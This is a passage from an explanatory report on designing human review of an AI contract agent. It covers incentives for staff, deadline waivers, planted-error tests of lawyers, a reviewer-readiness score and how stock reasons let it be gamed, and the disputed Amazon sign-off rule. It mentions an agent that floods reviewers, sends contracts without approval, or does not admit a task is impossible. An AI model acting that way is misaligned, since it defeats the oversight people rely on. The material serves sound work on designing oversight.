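The company pays for delays from a central budget, and the general counsel sets the threshold. Charging the sales team would lead it to ask fewer questions, and charging the legal department would give its lawyers a reason to approve quickly. Charging the team that runs the agent seems fairer, since that team can improve the agent, but it could also cut its costs by arguing for a threshold higher than $50,000. Because no department pays, nobody has a strong reason to keep delays short, so the finance department publishes the total cost of delays each month.

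The company also changes when a sale counts towards commission. If a complete supplier contract reaches the lawyers before the quarter ends, the related sale counts for that quarter even if the signature comes as much as ten working days later. The account manager in the opening example had $60 to gain from speaking up and an expected $400 to lose. If she now loses her $2,000 commission only when the deal collapses, and the chance of that is 2%, her expected cost falls to $40, which is less than her gain, so she speaks up. Incomplete drafts don't qualify, because salespeople might submit them just to secure the date.

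An unnecessary question doesn't count against the person who asked it. Managers see how many questions concern each type of clause, but not who asked them. If 15 people ask about the same harmless clause, the legal department adds it to the list of approved wordings. Some people will ask too often, but each question the assistant can settle takes only five minutes.

The agent needs a limit on how many questions it can ask, because a faulty or manipulated agent could flood the lawyers. Sato requires such a limit for the same reason. Contracts that raise questions after the agent reaches the limit must still wait for a person, or flooding the system would become a way to avoid review.

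The effort of explaining a decision also affects what reviewers choose. In Sato's current draft, a person who ends an agent's session must give a written reason, but one who approves an action usually needn't, except in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations. Refusing a single action doesn't seem to require a reason either. Ending a session is drastic, so the requirement is understandable, but it makes approving easier than stopping for a tired reviewer who thinks the session should end. In the contract system, a lawyer can hold a contract with one click but must write a sentence to approve it despite an altered clause.

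### Exceptions near a deadline

Only the general counsel or her deputy can waive a check, though a salesperson can request a waiver. Each waiver covers one contract and records who requested it, who granted it, when, what the delay would have cost and which questions remained open. A lawyer checks the contract the following week. It may be too late to cancel by then, but the company can still learn from any mistake.

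For the $30,000 price rise, a waiver is reasonable if the contract is ordinary. But if an altered liability clause raises the chance of a serious error to 10%, the check is also worth $30,000 and the waiver gains nothing. These estimates are rough, and a salesperson who wants a waiver may exaggerate the cost of waiting. The company can use the record to compare the salesperson's estimate with what the supplier did on other occasions.

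AWS has a similar rule for standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an action without asking each time. Each approval should cover a specific command or resource, and the company should be able to audit and revoke it. AWS advises against approving every future action of a given type. Likewise, the general counsel can't waive checks for "everything closing today".

The general counsel isn't fully independent either, because her bonus may depend on the company's results, so the board's audit committee reviews the waivers each quarter. The general counsel may also cause delays on the last afternoon, which is a reason to have a deputy but not to give the head of sales the power to grant waivers.

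### Testing the pathway

Each week, the company adds ten copies of old contracts with planted errors to the lawyers' queue. A block at the final step prevents the agent from sending them. The lawyers know about the tests but not which contracts are tests, and the results don't affect their appraisals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

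One week proves little. If the lawyers catch six of the ten errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. A whole quarter gives 130 errors, but that is still only about four for each of the 30 hours in a lawyer's review week. The company therefore groups the hours into five periods and assigns the errors to them at random:

| When the lawyers received the contract | Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate |
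|---|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| The other four periods | 104 | 68 | 65% |
| Whole quarter | 130 | 75 | 58% |

The overall rate of 58% is close to the 60% the company assumed, but it hides a serious problem on Friday afternoons. Only two of the 26 errors would fall on the last afternoon of the quarter, so the company needs a separate exercise that recreates that day's workload.

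The lawyers may also catch the kinds of error the company thought to plant but miss unfamiliar ones, which the catch rate wouldn't show. The rate counts a $10,000 error the same as a $500,000 one, and the company would have given every contract nine minutes if it had gone by this rate. After the quarter ends, the lawyers check a random sample of 15 contracts that nobody reviewed to find out how often the agent is wrong in them.

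Planted errors can also test other parts of the pathway. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving the agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it says so. The company could remove an appendix from a test contract and check whether the case file notes that it is missing. Once a quarter, it could also send a test contract to a lawyer who is away and tell the other lawyers not to answer. If the agent tries to send the contract without an answer, the default on silence has failed.

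Response times are easy to collect but can mislead. If 50 of the 60 questions are answered in ten minutes and the other ten in nine hours, the median is ten minutes, even though the ten slow answers may have come after the 4 p.m. signing. The share of questions settled before the signing is more useful, but a quick answer can still be careless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer on more complex cases and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise.

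Sato turns such signals into a score for the reviewer's readiness, which ranges from 0 to 1:

score = 0.25L + 0.20V + 0.20R + 0.20S + 0.15E

L falls when decisions become very fast, V when they are all the same, R when the reviewer skips the recommended written reasons, S late in a long session, and E when there are signs of stress. By default, the system blocks further approvals for 30 minutes if the score is below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in under ten seconds each. In Sato's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the system intervenes after the approver's decision time falls from 45 seconds to under three seconds.

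The formula has a gap because stock reasons can satisfy it. Suppose the approver is early in the permitted session and shows no stress, so L and V are 0 while S and E are 1. The score is then 0.35 + 0.20R. If the approver pastes a stock sentence into a quarter of the cases that call for a reason, the score reaches 0.40 and the approvals continue. Mitchell and colleagues warn more generally that people may learn to satisfy a measure without doing the work it is meant to measure.

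The company should compare waivers on ordinary days with those on deadline days. If the general counsel waives 3 of 100 checks in an ordinary week and 12 of 100 in the last week before a deadline, deadline pressure may be weakening the procedure. But delays also cost more in that last week, so some increase is justified. The company can compare the recorded costs of delay, and the errors that lawyers later find, for both periods. Even if there are few waivers, staff may be avoiding the checks in other ways. One sign of this would be a sudden increase in contracts worth just under $50,000.

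### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. According to Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026), the report cited an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. A later Straits Times column used the rule as an example of companies relying on experienced people for the final decision.

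In a public statement, Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) relays the Financial Times's claim that a document for the meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the reference.

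NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the extra steps depended on the system's importance rather than the use of AI.

If the reported rule existed, approval would depend on who made the change and with what tool. A junior engineer's correction to a help page would need approval, while a senior engineer's change to the payment system would not. The rule could also overload the reviewers. If 20 engineers each made six AI-assisted changes a day and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 30 hours a day. The restrictions on 335 important systems are closer to the contract example, where the trigger depends on the possible loss.

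The outdated wiki is like the outdated standard terms the contract agent might use. A senior engineer might have spotted the bad advice, but could also have trusted the same wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to systems that let one person's mistake spread too far, which suggests limiting the damage a single change can do, as well as reviewing changes.

A separate dispute concerns an outage at AWS. The Stack reports that AWS afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems) without specifying who counts as a peer. A reviewer with the same release deadline as the person requesting access would have much the same reason to want it approved.

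### How well tested the design is

Nobody has tested this combination of measures. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and neither AWS's guidance nor Sato's draft reports a trial. AWS also sells the tools it recommends. The evidence for the individual measures comes mostly from other settings.

| Choice | Evidence so far | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a view before seeing the recommendation | In puzzle experiments, people under time pressure followed less bad advice | Whether this helps lawyers reading contracts |
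| Sending fewer, riskier cases to reviewers | Turan's simulation supports it if reviewers tire; Yan found that standing rules could weaken oversight | The $50,000 threshold and the 20-minute review |
| Asking for help before stopping work | Toyota's plants have long used it, but without a controlled comparison | The 4 p.m. signing and 30-minute answer |
| Letting the agent ask for help | In software repair tasks, agents with an escalation tool stopped sooner | Whether a contract agent would notice what is missing |
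| Not penalising mistaken questions | Go-arounds rose at Porter Airlines after a no-fault policy and other changes | How much the policy itself contributed |
| Waiting when nobody answers | AWS, Sato and IMDA favour it, without reporting a trial | Whether the losses avoided exceed the cost of delays |
| Protecting commission, charging delays centrally and restricting waivers | Larkin found that salespeople cut prices to close deals on dates that paid them more | Whether these measures make people speak up |

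The incentive measures have the weakest support, although they address the account manager's main reason for staying silent. The company could test them over several ordinary quarters before relying on them. It could give the commission protection to a randomly chosen half of its sales teams and put the same altered clauses in test contracts for every team. If the protected teams asked about more of those clauses than the other teams, the protection would probably be working. If they also asked more about harmless clauses, it would be producing unnecessary questions too.
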